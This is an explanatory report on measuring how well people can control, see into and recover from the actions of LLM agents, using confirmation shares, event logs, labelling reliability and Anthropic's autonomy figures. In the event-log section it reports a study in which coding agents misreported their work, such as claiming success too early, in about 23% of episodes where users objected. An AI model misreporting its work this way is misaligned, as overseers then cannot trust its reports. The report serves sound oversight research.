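# Measuring control, transparency, error recovery and user learning in interfaces to large language models

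## What the indicators are and where they come from

Human-centred AI is artificial intelligence designed and judged by whether its users can understand it, direct it and benefit from it, as well as by its task performance. Judging a system this way requires measuring how people work with it. Six measures can be used for systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants: the share of actions that need the user's confirmation, the availability of pause and undo, the visibility of intermediate steps, the time needed to recover from errors, calibrated trust, and what users learn. They cover control, transparency, error handling and user learning.

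### One session in an office

An employee of a small firm types "deal with this morning's mail" into an assistant. The assistant reads the new messages, drafts a reply to a customer, deletes an old price list that a newer one has replaced, and pays a supplier's invoice for €1,840. Before the payment, a box shows the amount and recipient, and the employee clicks "Approve", but no box appears before the deletion. Twenty minutes later, she discovers that the deleted file held the only record of the discounts she had agreed with two customers.

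The assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, the model can only produce text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools that can take actions, such as a mail program, a file store or a bank's payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. In this case, the call names the payment tool and gives the supplier's account number and the sum. Ordinary software reads the call, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes another call or its final answer.

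A confirmation prompt interrupts this loop by holding a call until the user approves or refuses it. The software's settings determine which calls it holds, and nobody in this office had included deletions.

An action is counted here as one operation in which the system reads or changes something outside the conversation. Saving the draft reply in the mailbox counts, but showing it in the chat window does not. Opening fourteen messages could be one action or fourteen, so a percentage of actions means little until its author has stated the counting rule. Consequential actions, such as the payment and the deletion, are those that are hard to reverse or that affect money, other people, private data or important files.

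Control is the employee's ability to decide what the assistant does, both before and while it acts. Its indicators include the share of actions that wait for her confirmation and the availability of pause and undo. Transparency is whether she could have seen, at the time, that the assistant was deleting a file and which file it was, so it is measured by the visibility of intermediate steps. Error handling is measured by recovery time, which starts at the deletion rather than when she noticed it, and so includes the twenty minutes that passed before anyone began repairs.

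User learning concerns what she takes away from the episode. She might conclude that the assistant handles invoices well and files badly, and check its work accordingly. Her trust would then be calibrated, meaning high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. After a year of using the assistant, she might also be better or worse at handling the mail without it, so the measure of user learning includes how well people perform unaided.

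### The older principles

Most of these concerns predate language models. In *Improving a human-computer dialogue*, Molich and Nielsen (1990) complained that collections of interface guidelines could exceed 400 pages, so designers did not consult them, and offered nine principles instead. Several closely fit the office session: keeping the user informed about what is happening, providing clearly marked exits from unwanted states, writing error messages that help the user continue, and, better still, preventing errors. In a companion paper, *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) proposed the same list as a basis for inspecting interfaces.

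Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applies the list almost unchanged to current agents. The marked exit becomes a stop button, or a way to branch a conversation from an earlier point. Error prevention becomes the line-by-line comparison of old and new code that a programmer sees before accepting an agent's changes.

The 1990 article also tested whether experts can judge an interface by checking it against such a list. Molich and Nielsen published a deliberately flawed design for a telephone directory service in the Danish edition of *Computerworld* and invited readers to find the faults. Seventy-seven people entered, many of them working designers and programmers, and most seem to have spent two to five hours on it. The average entry mentioned 11.2 (37%) of the 30 problems on Molich and Nielsen's list, and the winner found 18. Eight of the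 problems were serious enough to stop some people from using the system, and the average entry caught 3.5 of these. More than half of the entries (55%) mentioned nothing under error prevention. The list was Molich and Nielsen's own judgement, since no real users had tried the design, and they admit that the entries alerted them to two problems they had missed. The contest is old and the interface was a text terminal, but an agent that reads mail and moves money is hardly easier to inspect, so the result is a good reason to watch people use a system before judging it.

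The same tradition has an official form in ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), standard 9241-110 of the International Organization for Standardization, which draws on Molich's and Nielsen's work among other sources. It sets out seven principles, four of which correspond to the concerns here:

- **Controllability:** the user keeps control of the interface and the interaction, including its speed and sequence.
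- **Self-descriptiveness:** the system presents the information that makes its capabilities and use obvious.
- **Use error robustness:** the system helps the user to avoid errors, tolerates those it can identify and assists recovery.
- **Learnability:** the system helps people to discover what it can do and how to use it, and keeps the need for learning small.

These categories overlap. In ISO's example, a person who presses undo repeatedly to try out styles for a presentation is exercising control, while a person who presses it to take back a mistake is recovering from an error. A raw count of undos therefore mixes control with error recovery.

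A more serious difficulty is that the principle covers only use errors. The standard defines a use error as something the user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected, and it excludes system malfunctions. Suppose the assistant had picked the wrong supplier's account and the employee had approved the payment without reading it. Her click would be a use error. The assistant's choice of account would arguably be a malfunction, so the principle would not cover it, even though the problem began there. The standard's scope also leaves out the specifics of "artificial intelligence features", and ISO confirmed the 2020 text as current in 2025.

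### Systems that guess

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) covers systems that act on a guess about what the user wants. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software may take the next step. Horvitz's test system at Microsoft Research, LookOut, read the email message a user had just opened and looked for signs of a meeting. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting, LookOut waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it could not work out a day and time, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user.

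The confirmation prompt and the stop button follow directly from two of Horvitz's twelve principles. One is that a system should ask when it is uncertain, but weigh this against the disruption of bothering the user needlessly. The other is that users should be able to start or end an automated service directly. Mistakes were less serious in LookOut than in a present-day agent, where a bad guess about an invoice costs €1,840. LookOut put its guess on the screen, and the user could edit the appointment before saving it, so a bad guess took only a few seconds to fix.

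*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from research and industry into 18 guidelines. Horvitz was a co-author, and eight of the 18 correspond to principles in his 1999 paper. According to the 2019 paper, older usability rules such as consistency and error prevention are hard to follow with AI, because the same input can produce different responses over time and errors are common. Five of the guidelines therefore cover what should happen when the system is wrong. It should be easy to call up, dismiss and correct, do less when in doubt, and let the user find out why it did what it did.

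Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners look for applications and violations of the guidelines in 20 products. The study showed that the guidelines were relevant and, after some rewording, clear, but it did not test whether people do better with products that follow them. The researchers had discarded "build trust" early on as too vague to design for directly. That is a fair objection, and one reason to measure trust against the system's actual record. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* warns designers against using the list as a simple checklist.

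Much of this work is now called "human-centred AI". Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, describe it as an approach that emphasises augmenting human capabilities, empowering users and attending to ethics, while people retain control. They cite 2020 work by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and earlier work by Xu for this view.

User learning has the least precedent of the four concerns. Learnability in the ISO standard is about learning to operate the system. Horvitz's last principle and one of the 2019 guidelines are about the software learning about the user. The closest precedents are the first two of the 2019 guidelines, under which designers should make clear what a system can do and how often it may make mistakes. None of these lists includes a principle about whether the person gets better or worse at the work itself.

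### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, including remote biometric identification and certain uses in the administration of justice. An assistant that sorts mail and pays invoices would probably not be in that class, but the Act's article on human oversight is still the closest thing to an official list of what an overseer should be able to do.

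Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be in a position to

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
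- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Halting alone does not satisfy those last words. If an agent stops after deleting the old price list but before saving the new one, it has halted but left the firm without a price list.

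The duty concerning automation bias is the least tangible item. The 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes this bias as overtrust in AI outputs. A provider can issue a warning about overtrust without changing anyone's behaviour. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce, and finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

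Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

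*Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from the Danish standards body, says the delay was partly meant to give companies standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Agreed indicators would fit naturally in those standards, because Article 14 itself doesn't specify how quickly a stop button must work or the rate at which overseers must catch mistakes. The standards were still being developed at the end of November 2026, when the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed the conduct of the bodies responsible for developing them.

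Researchers have not settled the matter either. Zhao and Xu list "the absence of universal frameworks" among the obstacles to standards for human-AI interaction. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, observe that each discipline defines "human-centred" differently when measuring it. They propose three qualities for describing how well a person and a machine share a task, but leave open how to measure them reliably. Two reports may therefore define "confirmation rate" differently, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing the rates.

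### Existence, use and effect

Claims about control and transparency rest on three kinds of evidence: that a feature exists, that people use it, and that it achieves its purpose when they do. Much confusion comes from offering one kind in place of another.

| Feature | It exists | People use it | It works when used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt | A box appears before the payment | Users answer it and leave prompts switched on | Users refuse a wrong payment |
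| Stop button | The screen shows one while the agent runs | Users press it when a run goes astray | The agent halts promptly and in a safe state |
| Undo | The menu offers it | Users choose it after a mistake | Everything the action changed returns to its earlier state |
| List of steps | The screen lists the deletion | Users open the list and read it | Users can tell which file has gone, and the list matches what the agent did |

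In the office session, the employee responded to a prompt that appeared before the payment. Nobody knows whether the prompt worked, because the invoice was genuine and "Approve" was the right answer whether or not she had read the prompt. To find out, a tester would have to disable the payment, insert a false invoice and see whether she refused to approve it.

The sources can also be sorted by whether they address existence, use or effect. The 49 practitioners who looked for guidelines at work in 20 products mostly gathered evidence of existence. Article 14 addresses all three levels. Most of its list concerns existence, because it covers what the design must enable people to do. The requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" relates to effect, but the article gives no test for it. The article requires use in only one case. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric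 identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where this is disproportionate under the law.

Each kind of evidence also takes different work to collect. A tester can find out which features exist by spending an afternoon with the product. Measuring use requires records of ordinary sessions, and measuring effect usually requires a session in which the tester knows what went wrong. Rare use is the hardest finding to interpret. If nobody pressed the stop button all month, users may have failed to find it, or the agent may have given them no reason to press it. A count of button presses is not enough to determine which.

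## Recording sessions so that the indicators can be calculated

A month in which no one pressed the stop button is easier to interpret if we know what the agent was doing. Finding out requires an event log, which lists each action by the system or the user in time order.

### The minimum event log

Eleven fields are enough for the measures of control, transparency and error recovery.

| Field | What to record | Indicators that need it |
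|---|---|---|
| Task | The user's request and an identifier | Every figure given per task |
| Action | Tool, time and a unique number | Confirmation share (actions with a prompt, out of all actions); step coverage (actions the user could see, out of all actions) |
| Arguments | File name, recipient, sum | Step fidelity (whether a displayed step matches what ran) |
| Consequence label | Consequential or not, and why | Confirmation coverage (consequential actions with a prompt, out of all consequential actions); prompt precision (prompts about consequential actions, out of all prompts) |
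| Prompt shown | Its text and time | All the confirmation measures |
| User's response | Approval, refusal or dismissal, and its time | Approval rate; catch rate, when a tester has planted errors |
| Step displayed | What appeared on the screen, and when | Step coverage; step fidelity |
| Stop | Time of the command and of the halt | Stop latency |
| Undo | The action the user tried to reverse | Restore rate (undo attempts that bring everything back) |
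| Error start | Time of the first wrong action | Recovery time |
| Restored state | Time and result of a check on the files or accounts affected | Restore rate; recovery time |

Calibrated trust also requires knowing whether each output was right, and user learning requires a test that people take without the assistant.

The software that carries out the calls should write the log, because a model's account of its own work is unreliable. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its work, for instance by claiming success too early. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, also want the agent's operating environment to write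 such a log automatically.

Software cannot fill in every field, though. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, which documents the event log of its coding agent Claude Code, describes an entry that marks each completed call as a success or a failure. A log like that would record the deletion of the old price list as a success, because the file was deleted as ordered. Only a person who knows about the lost discounts can record it as an error.

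Claude Code's log is otherwise detailed about confirmation. For each permission decision, it records the tool, the call's identifier, the outcome and where the decision came from. It distinguishes a one-time "yes" from "yes, and don't ask again", and a "no" from a prompt the user dismissed. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), an independent guide to the log of OpenAI's Codex, shows a similar record of which commands a user approved. In Claude Code, neither the decision entry nor the result entry has a field for how consequential the action was, so somebody has to add that label.

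Some of these fields are also easy to misread. When a user chooses "don't ask again" in an interactive session, Claude Code logs that choice once as a user decision and attributes later matching calls to the settings. In sessions run by another program, it logs those later calls as user decisions too, so an analyst who counts them as prompts will count too many. Before version 2.1.216, it also logged some failed prompt requests as refusals by the user. A comparison across that update could therefore show fewer refusals even if users behaved the same way.

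### What counts as one action

*AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding-agent sessions on GitHub, contains 363,624 tasks, 635,886 sessions, 28.5 million tool calls and 75.6 million log entries. That is about 78 calls and 208 entries per task, so a rate calculated from these logs can vary widely depending on which unit is used as the denominator.

Tool calls do not quite match actions, although they are the obvious unit to count. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had opted in to public logging. The two million tool calls in these sessions include 8,601 questions to the user and 7,898 updates to a to-do list, and few of these questions and updates affect anything outside the conversation. Conversely, a single call can run a command that moves one file, deletes another and uploads a third.

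The calculations from here on use one invented log, from an assistant like the one in the office:

- The assistant carried out 100 tasks and made 2,000 tool calls, each of which counts as one action.
- Sixty of the calls were consequential.
- Users saw 400 confirmation prompts, each about a different call, and 48 of these concerned consequential actions.
- Users answered every prompt and approved 388.

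The confirmation share depends on the unit the analyst counts, even when the users' experience is identical. The share is 400 / 2,000, or 20%, if the analyst counts calls. Suppose the 2,000 calls form 500 user-level steps, which are pieces of work that a user would describe as one thing, such as "check the invoice against the order". If 250 of these steps contain at least one prompt, the share by step is 250 / 500, or 50%. The share by task could be as high as 100%, since 400 prompts are enough to put one in every task.

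Steps are closer to what the user notices, but two analysts may disagree about where each step begins and ends. A program can count calls, but their number depends on how the model divides up its work. If a new model did the same 100 tasks in 1,000 calls, with the same 400 prompts, the confirmation share would rise from 20% to 40% even though users were interrupted no more often. Publishing both shares, with the raw counts and the counting rule, is therefore safest. Some data cannot be grouped into the larger units. For example, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports difficulty linking requests from Anthropic's public programming interface into sessions.

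### Labelling the consequential actions

Identifying the 60 consequential calls among the 2,000 requires a written rule, such as counting every payment, every message to an outsider and every deletion without a backup. Two people then apply the rule separately to the same calls. They should see each call's arguments but not whether a prompt appeared, because a prompt suggests that the developers thought the action important.

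Baumann and colleagues used a similar procedure for other labels, such as whether a user's message pushed back against the agent. For each type of label, two of the researchers refined the rules until they agreed on 10 examples, labelled 90 more independently, and then discussed their disagreements to settle 100 reference labels. They sorted pushback into four categories and agreed in 80 of the 90 cases (88.9%).

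Some agreement happens by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.83 for pushback and 0.66 for sorting users into four behavioural types, where raw agreement was 78.9%. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), which draws on 559 of the SWE-chat sessions, names kappa as a suitable check on its coding scheme but reports no value.

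Consequential actions are rare, which makes both raw agreement and kappa hard to interpret. Suppose that, before any discussion, two raters each mark 60 of the 2,000 calls as consequential, and 40 of those calls are marked by both. They disagree about 40 calls and agree about 1,960, so raw agreement is 98%. Chance agreement is 0.03² + 0.97², or 94.2%, because each rater leaves 97% of the calls unmarked. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.66. A rater who marked no calls would still agree with either of these raters on 97% of them, with a kappa of 0.

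Tang and colleagues report raw agreement instead of kappa, because kappa can be low when one category dominates, even if the raters agree most of the time. This concern is reasonable, but raw agreement is more misleading for consequence labels because it can be very high even when the raters have missed half of the consequential calls. The plain counts are more useful than either measure. In the example, at least one rater marked 80 calls as consequential and both marked 40. If the raters settled every dispute in favour of "consequential", the denominator of confirmation coverage would grow from 60 to 80.

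### A language model as labeller

Two people can label 2,000 calls in a few days, but labelling two million by hand is impractical. Large studies therefore use a language model to label most of the calls and check its labels against a sample that people have labelled.

Baumann and colleagues labelled pushback with a small, cheap model that matched the reference label in 67% of cases, or 79% when it only had to identify whether the user had pushed back at all. The best model they tried reached 74% and 83%. Their finding that users push back after roughly 46% of prompts is based on the cheaper model's labels.

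Tang and colleagues had a model rate how much damage each episode did, which is the closest of these tasks to labelling consequences. The model was right 64% of the time on a sample of 100, and the two human raters had agreed with each other on only 71%. It put just 11 of the 16,118 episodes in the category "hard to reverse", so a few wrong labels could halve or double that count. Models can also over-report. At an earlier stage of the same study, a model's first pass found 29,896 episodes, and a second pass, which checked each against the evidence, kept 53.9%. In some of the false alarms, the model had flagged the agent's behaviour as unexpected, but the programmer had not complained.

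Even an accurate labeller can be wrong about most of the calls it flags, because few calls are consequential. In the invented log, a labeller that is right about 95% of consequential calls and 95% of harmless ones would find 57 of the 60 consequential calls but also flag 97 of the 1,940 harmless ones. Only 57 of its 154 flags (37%) would be correct. People should therefore review every call the labeller flags, plus a sample of the calls it doesn't flag. A random sample of 100 calls from the whole log would contain about three consequential ones, far too few to test the labeller on.

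A more basic requirement is that the model gives the same label when it processes the same material twice. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested this with psychometric methods. They divided 15 anonymised Polish call-centre conversations, 52 minutes in all, into 552 segments. Three models rated the segments four times under identical settings, on 213 metrics covering, for example, the caller's emotions, engagement and intentions.

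The study measures repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which compares the variation between segments (B) with the variation between runs on the same segment (W). With four runs, the coefficient is (B − W) / (B + 3W) for a single run and (B − W) / B for the average of the four. If B is 10 and W is 1, the coefficient is 0.69 for a single run, which the study classes as "moderate", and 0.90 for the average, which it classes as "excellent". A report should therefore state which coefficient it gives. A system that reacts to users as they speak usually has only one run per segment.

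| Single-run reliability | GPT-4o audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics rated excellent (0.90 or more), out of 213 | 88 (41%) | 46 (22%) | 126 (59%) |
| Mean for metrics of emotion | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Mean for metrics of personal style and preferences | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Mean for metrics of conversational efficiency | 0.88 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Only 31 metrics (14.6%) had excellent repeatability in all three models. Averaging four runs raised that number to 89. Moving from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 made the efficiency metrics almost perfectly repeatable but the personal metrics less so, so a model update can make a previously reliable measure unreliable. Metrics that were repeatable within each model did not necessarily have similar values across models. Nine of the 31 had nearly the same values in every pair of models.

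The study did not test whether the ratings were correct, and a model can repeat the same mistake four times. Krzemińska and colleagues argue that people are not a stable reference for judging someone's inner state. Consequence labels ought to be easier to check, since a bank statement shows whether money moved. The study used only 15 calls and three models well behind current ones, so its percentages should not be carried over. Evaluators should still use its procedure of running the labeller several times on the same calls, and should repeat the check whenever the model changes.

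### Four sources of data

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Product logs | How often prompts appear in ordinary work, and how people answer them | Whether the user read a prompt, or whether approval was right |
| Laboratory studies | What people look at, understand and overlook | How they behave after months of prompts, with their own money at stake |
| Seeded tests, in which the tester plants a known error | Whether users catch that error | How often such errors arise by themselves |
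| Simulated users, usually a language model playing the user | Whether pause, stop and undo work across thousands of runs | Whether a person would notice, get tired or learn |

In the invented log, users refused 12 prompts and approved 388. The log alone doesn't show whether they were right to refuse those 12, or how many of the approvals were mistakes. A seeded test can show this because the tester knows which requests are false. But the tester also decides how many false requests to include and how obvious to make them, so the catch rate may not hold for subtler errors.

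Simulated users are cheap, and real logs can make them more realistic. Baumann and colleagues mention two benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, whose simulated users draw on SWE-chat sessions. They also report that real users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, a figure that a simulator can be checked against. A simulator that never interrupts is clearly unrealistic, but one with the right rate might still interrupt at the wrong moments, so simulated users are a poor basis for any claim about human attention.

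### What the log leaves out

Sessions that go badly are the most likely to be missing from a log. SWE-chat includes a session only when the programmer saves some of the resulting work, so it misses sessions in which people gave up and discarded everything. The sessions it does include average 73.2 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues estimate that if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2. Any success or recovery rate calculated from a log needs a similar estimate.

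The mix of users can also affect the indicators. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Between April and September 2026, the dataset grew from 205 to 707 repositories, and the proportion of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better agents and the new users may each explain some of that rise.

Some gaps are deliberate, such as those left by the 10% sample that the Codex guide recommends for routine monitoring. In the invented log, that sample would contain about six consequential actions, too few for a useful percentage. An analyst who has to sample should keep whole sessions, because a prompt is useless without its answer. The analyst should also keep every session that contains a consequential action and record how many of the others were dropped.

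Privacy protections remove further detail. By default, Claude Code omits the text of users' prompts and the arguments of tool calls from the log it exports. Without the arguments, a rater cannot tell whether the assistant deleted a temporary file or the only record of a discount. Baumann and colleagues kept the text but used software to remove names, email addresses, phone numbers and passwords before publication. A firm that measures its own assistant can label the tool calls first and then delete the arguments, keeping only the label, the reason for it and perhaps a price range. It should also keep response times from anyone who appraises staff, because the time an employee takes to click "Approve" reflects the employee's behaviour as well as the software's.

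The product's log doesn't record what people do outside the product. Tang and colleagues could not see when programmers rejected an agent's output without saying so or corrected the code by hand. In 90.67% of their episodes, the conversation did not show whether anyone had solved the problem. The office employee might phone a colleague, find the discounts in an old email and type them into a new file. The assistant's log would show a deletion but no undo or restored state, as if she had never recovered. Comparing copies of the file store from before and after the session would reveal the new file, but only the employee could say how long the search had taken.

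## Counting how often the user is asked to confirm

Phone calls to a colleague leave no trace in an assistant's log, but confirmation prompts do. That makes the share of actions that need confirmation the easiest of the six measures to calculate. It is also easy to misread, and needs two other ratios from the same log beside it:

confirmation share = actions preceded by a prompt / all actions

confirmation coverage = consequential actions preceded by a prompt / all consequential actions

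prompt precision = prompts about consequential actions / all prompts

In the invented log, the share is 400 / 2,000, or 20%, when each call counts as one action. Of the 60 consequential actions, 48 had a prompt, so coverage is 48 / 60, or 80%, and precision is 48 / 400, or 12%. The other 352 prompts interrupted users about harmless actions, while the assistant carried out 12 consequential actions without asking.

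### Why the share is not enough

The share ignores what the prompts are about. If all 400 had concerned file searches, the share would still be 20%, but coverage would be zero. When each prompt concerns a different action, as in this log, a simple equation connects the three ratios:

precision = coverage × (consequential actions / all actions) / share

Precision here is 0.80 × 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.12. Only 3% of the actions are consequential, so an assistant that asked about all of them and nothing else would have a share of 3%. An assistant with a lower share must miss some consequential actions. At a share of 20%, precision cannot exceed 15%, however well the developers choose the prompts. A drop in the share from 20% to 3% could therefore mean that the developers removed either all the needless prompts or all the useful ones.

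Of the three measures, coverage is closest to what people mean by control, but it usually rests on few cases. If 48 of 60 consequential actions had a prompt, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 88%, and the true uncertainty is larger because actions within one task tend to resemble each other. Disagreement about which actions are consequential adds more uncertainty. If 20 more actions were labeled consequential, coverage could range from 48/80 (60%) to 68/80 (85%), depending on how many of them had a prompt.

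An average can also hide the fact that the assistant never asks about one kind of action. Suppose the 60 actions were 14 payments, 34 messages to outsiders and 12 deletions, and the assistant asked about every payment and message but no deletions. Overall coverage is 80%, but coverage for deletions is 0%. The office employee lost her record of discounts because of this same gap. A report should give coverage for each kind of action.

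### Three shares for one product

The share of actions that users are asked to confirm can differ widely between the default settings, which a new user sees before changing anything, and actual use. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers can choose how independently an agent works, whatever its capabilities. They define five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this view, the default share reflects a developer's decision and does not indicate how good the model is.

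Published documents are the easiest place to look for the defaults. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded 45 items of information, including approval requirements, for each of 30 widely used agents. They worked from public material and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, so a blank under "approval requirements" may mean only that the developer has not documented them. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead proposes that an assessor read and score the code that runs the agent, which avoids the cost and risk of a live test.

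Documentation and code can show which kinds of action trigger a confirmation prompt, but not what percentage of actions do, because that depends on how often the agent performs each kind. To measure the percentage under default settings, a tester has to run a fixed set of tasks on a fresh installation.

By default, Claude Code requires users to approve each action manually, but some users change this setting. Anthropic found that even people with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with every action approved automatically, and this proportion rises with experience.

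The share that users experience can be lower still, because people may well let the agent do their longest jobs without prompts. In 80 of 100 invented sessions with such a product, the user approves each of 10 actions, and in each of the other 20, the agent performs 100 actions with no prompts. The default share is 100%. If the same tasks ran under each user's chosen settings, the average share per session would be 80%. The log, however, contains 800 prompts and 2,800 actions, so the share experienced is 29%. All three figures are correct, but a developer who publishes only the default share describes settings that many people no longer use.

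### When one answer covers many actions

A user can set a standing rule that lets later actions run without a prompt, for example by telling the assistant to stop asking about a certain folder. These actions count in the denominator of the share but not in the numerator, although they differ from actions the user was never asked about. Suppose a user had allowed deletions in one folder before the invented log began, and 7 of the 12 unprompted deletions took place there. Then 48 of the 60 consequential actions (80%) had their own prompt, 7 (12%) ran under a standing rule, and 5 (8%) had no permission beyond the original request. Those 5 are the first concern, although permission from a broad rule made months ago may not be much better.

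A single prompt can also cover a batch of actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests of a web-browsing agent, includes an example in which the agent asks once before deleting all the emails under one label. If there were 40 emails and each deletion counted as an action, adding this example to the invented log would raise the number of prompts from 400 to 401 and the number of actions preceded by a prompt from 400 to 440. The confirmation share is based on actions and prompt precision is based on prompts, so an analyst has to publish both totals when a log includes batches.

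With plan approval, the agent lists what it intends to do and the user approves the whole list with one click. If 30 actions follow and all of them count as confirmed, the share of confirmed actions for that task is 100%. A stricter rule counts an action only if the plan described it closely enough for the user to refuse it. Under this rule, a payment counts if the plan said "Pay the supplier €1,840" and the agent paid that supplier that sum. The deletion of a particular file does not count if the plan only said "Tidy up the price lists".

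Questions that the agent asks of its own accord belong in a separate count from requests for confirmation. "Which of the two suppliers did you mean?" may prevent a wrong payment, but it does not ask the user to approve or refuse one. The number of such questions can change even when nobody has changed the settings. In its guidance, OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is more likely to ask when the answer could materially change the result, and may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

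### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) counts such questions and estimates how often a person is involved at all. It uses two sources. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product used overwhelmingly for programming. Its public API carries agents built by thousands of customers, but there Anthropic had to examine tool calls individually, using a random sample of 998,481.

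Privacy constraints ruled out reading the customers' data by hand, so Anthropic's own model, Claude, labelled each call using the instructions and conversation around it. By these labels:

- 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

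None of these figures measures how often users are asked to confirm, because a safeguard may be a restriction that never produces a prompt, and a person may be involved by giving instructions. The figures also don't show what share of irreversible calls involved a person. About 27% of calls had no apparent human involvement, more than 30 times the proportion that looked irreversible, so people might have been involved in all of the irreversible calls or none of them.

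Actions can also be consequential without being irreversible. The study's examples include groups of calls that retrieved patients' medical records and others that traded cryptocurrency. Looking up a record leaves nothing to reverse, but it exposes private data. The trading calls had an average risk score of only 2.2 out of 10, even though real trades would involve money. Anthropic could not establish whether the trades were real.

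A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Both explanations are plausible, but the gap does not show that people are absent when the stakes are high, because a simple task such as paying an invoice can have higher stakes than a complex one such as writing a compiler as a hobby.

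When Anthropic checked a sample of Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. One reason is that a transcript can include the words of people who aren't directing the agent, such as users whose messages it moderates. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. These bounds apply only to involvement visible in the transcript, since a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

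The 0.8% figure is less reliable, because false alarms can make up a large share of any rare label. Wrongly flagging 1% of reversible calls would produce about 9,900 false alarms, more than the reported total of about 8,000. The sample also mixes real work with safety tests, which seem to account for several of the riskiest groups. Because Anthropic sampled calls, an agent that makes 500 small edits counts 500 times as much as one that sends a single email. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

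In Claude Code, Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why it stopped work, using 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Proportion |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before taking an action | 11% |

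Only the last row resembles a confirmation prompt, so counting every stop as a confirmation would overstate the number of confirmations about ninefold. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

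The company concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells the agents that such a requirement would slow down, and the study did not measure harm, so the results cannot show what the prompts prevented. Still, the conclusion is consistent with the invented log, where asking about all 2,000 actions would raise coverage to 100% but lower precision to 3%.

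### Developers' tests of whether the model asks

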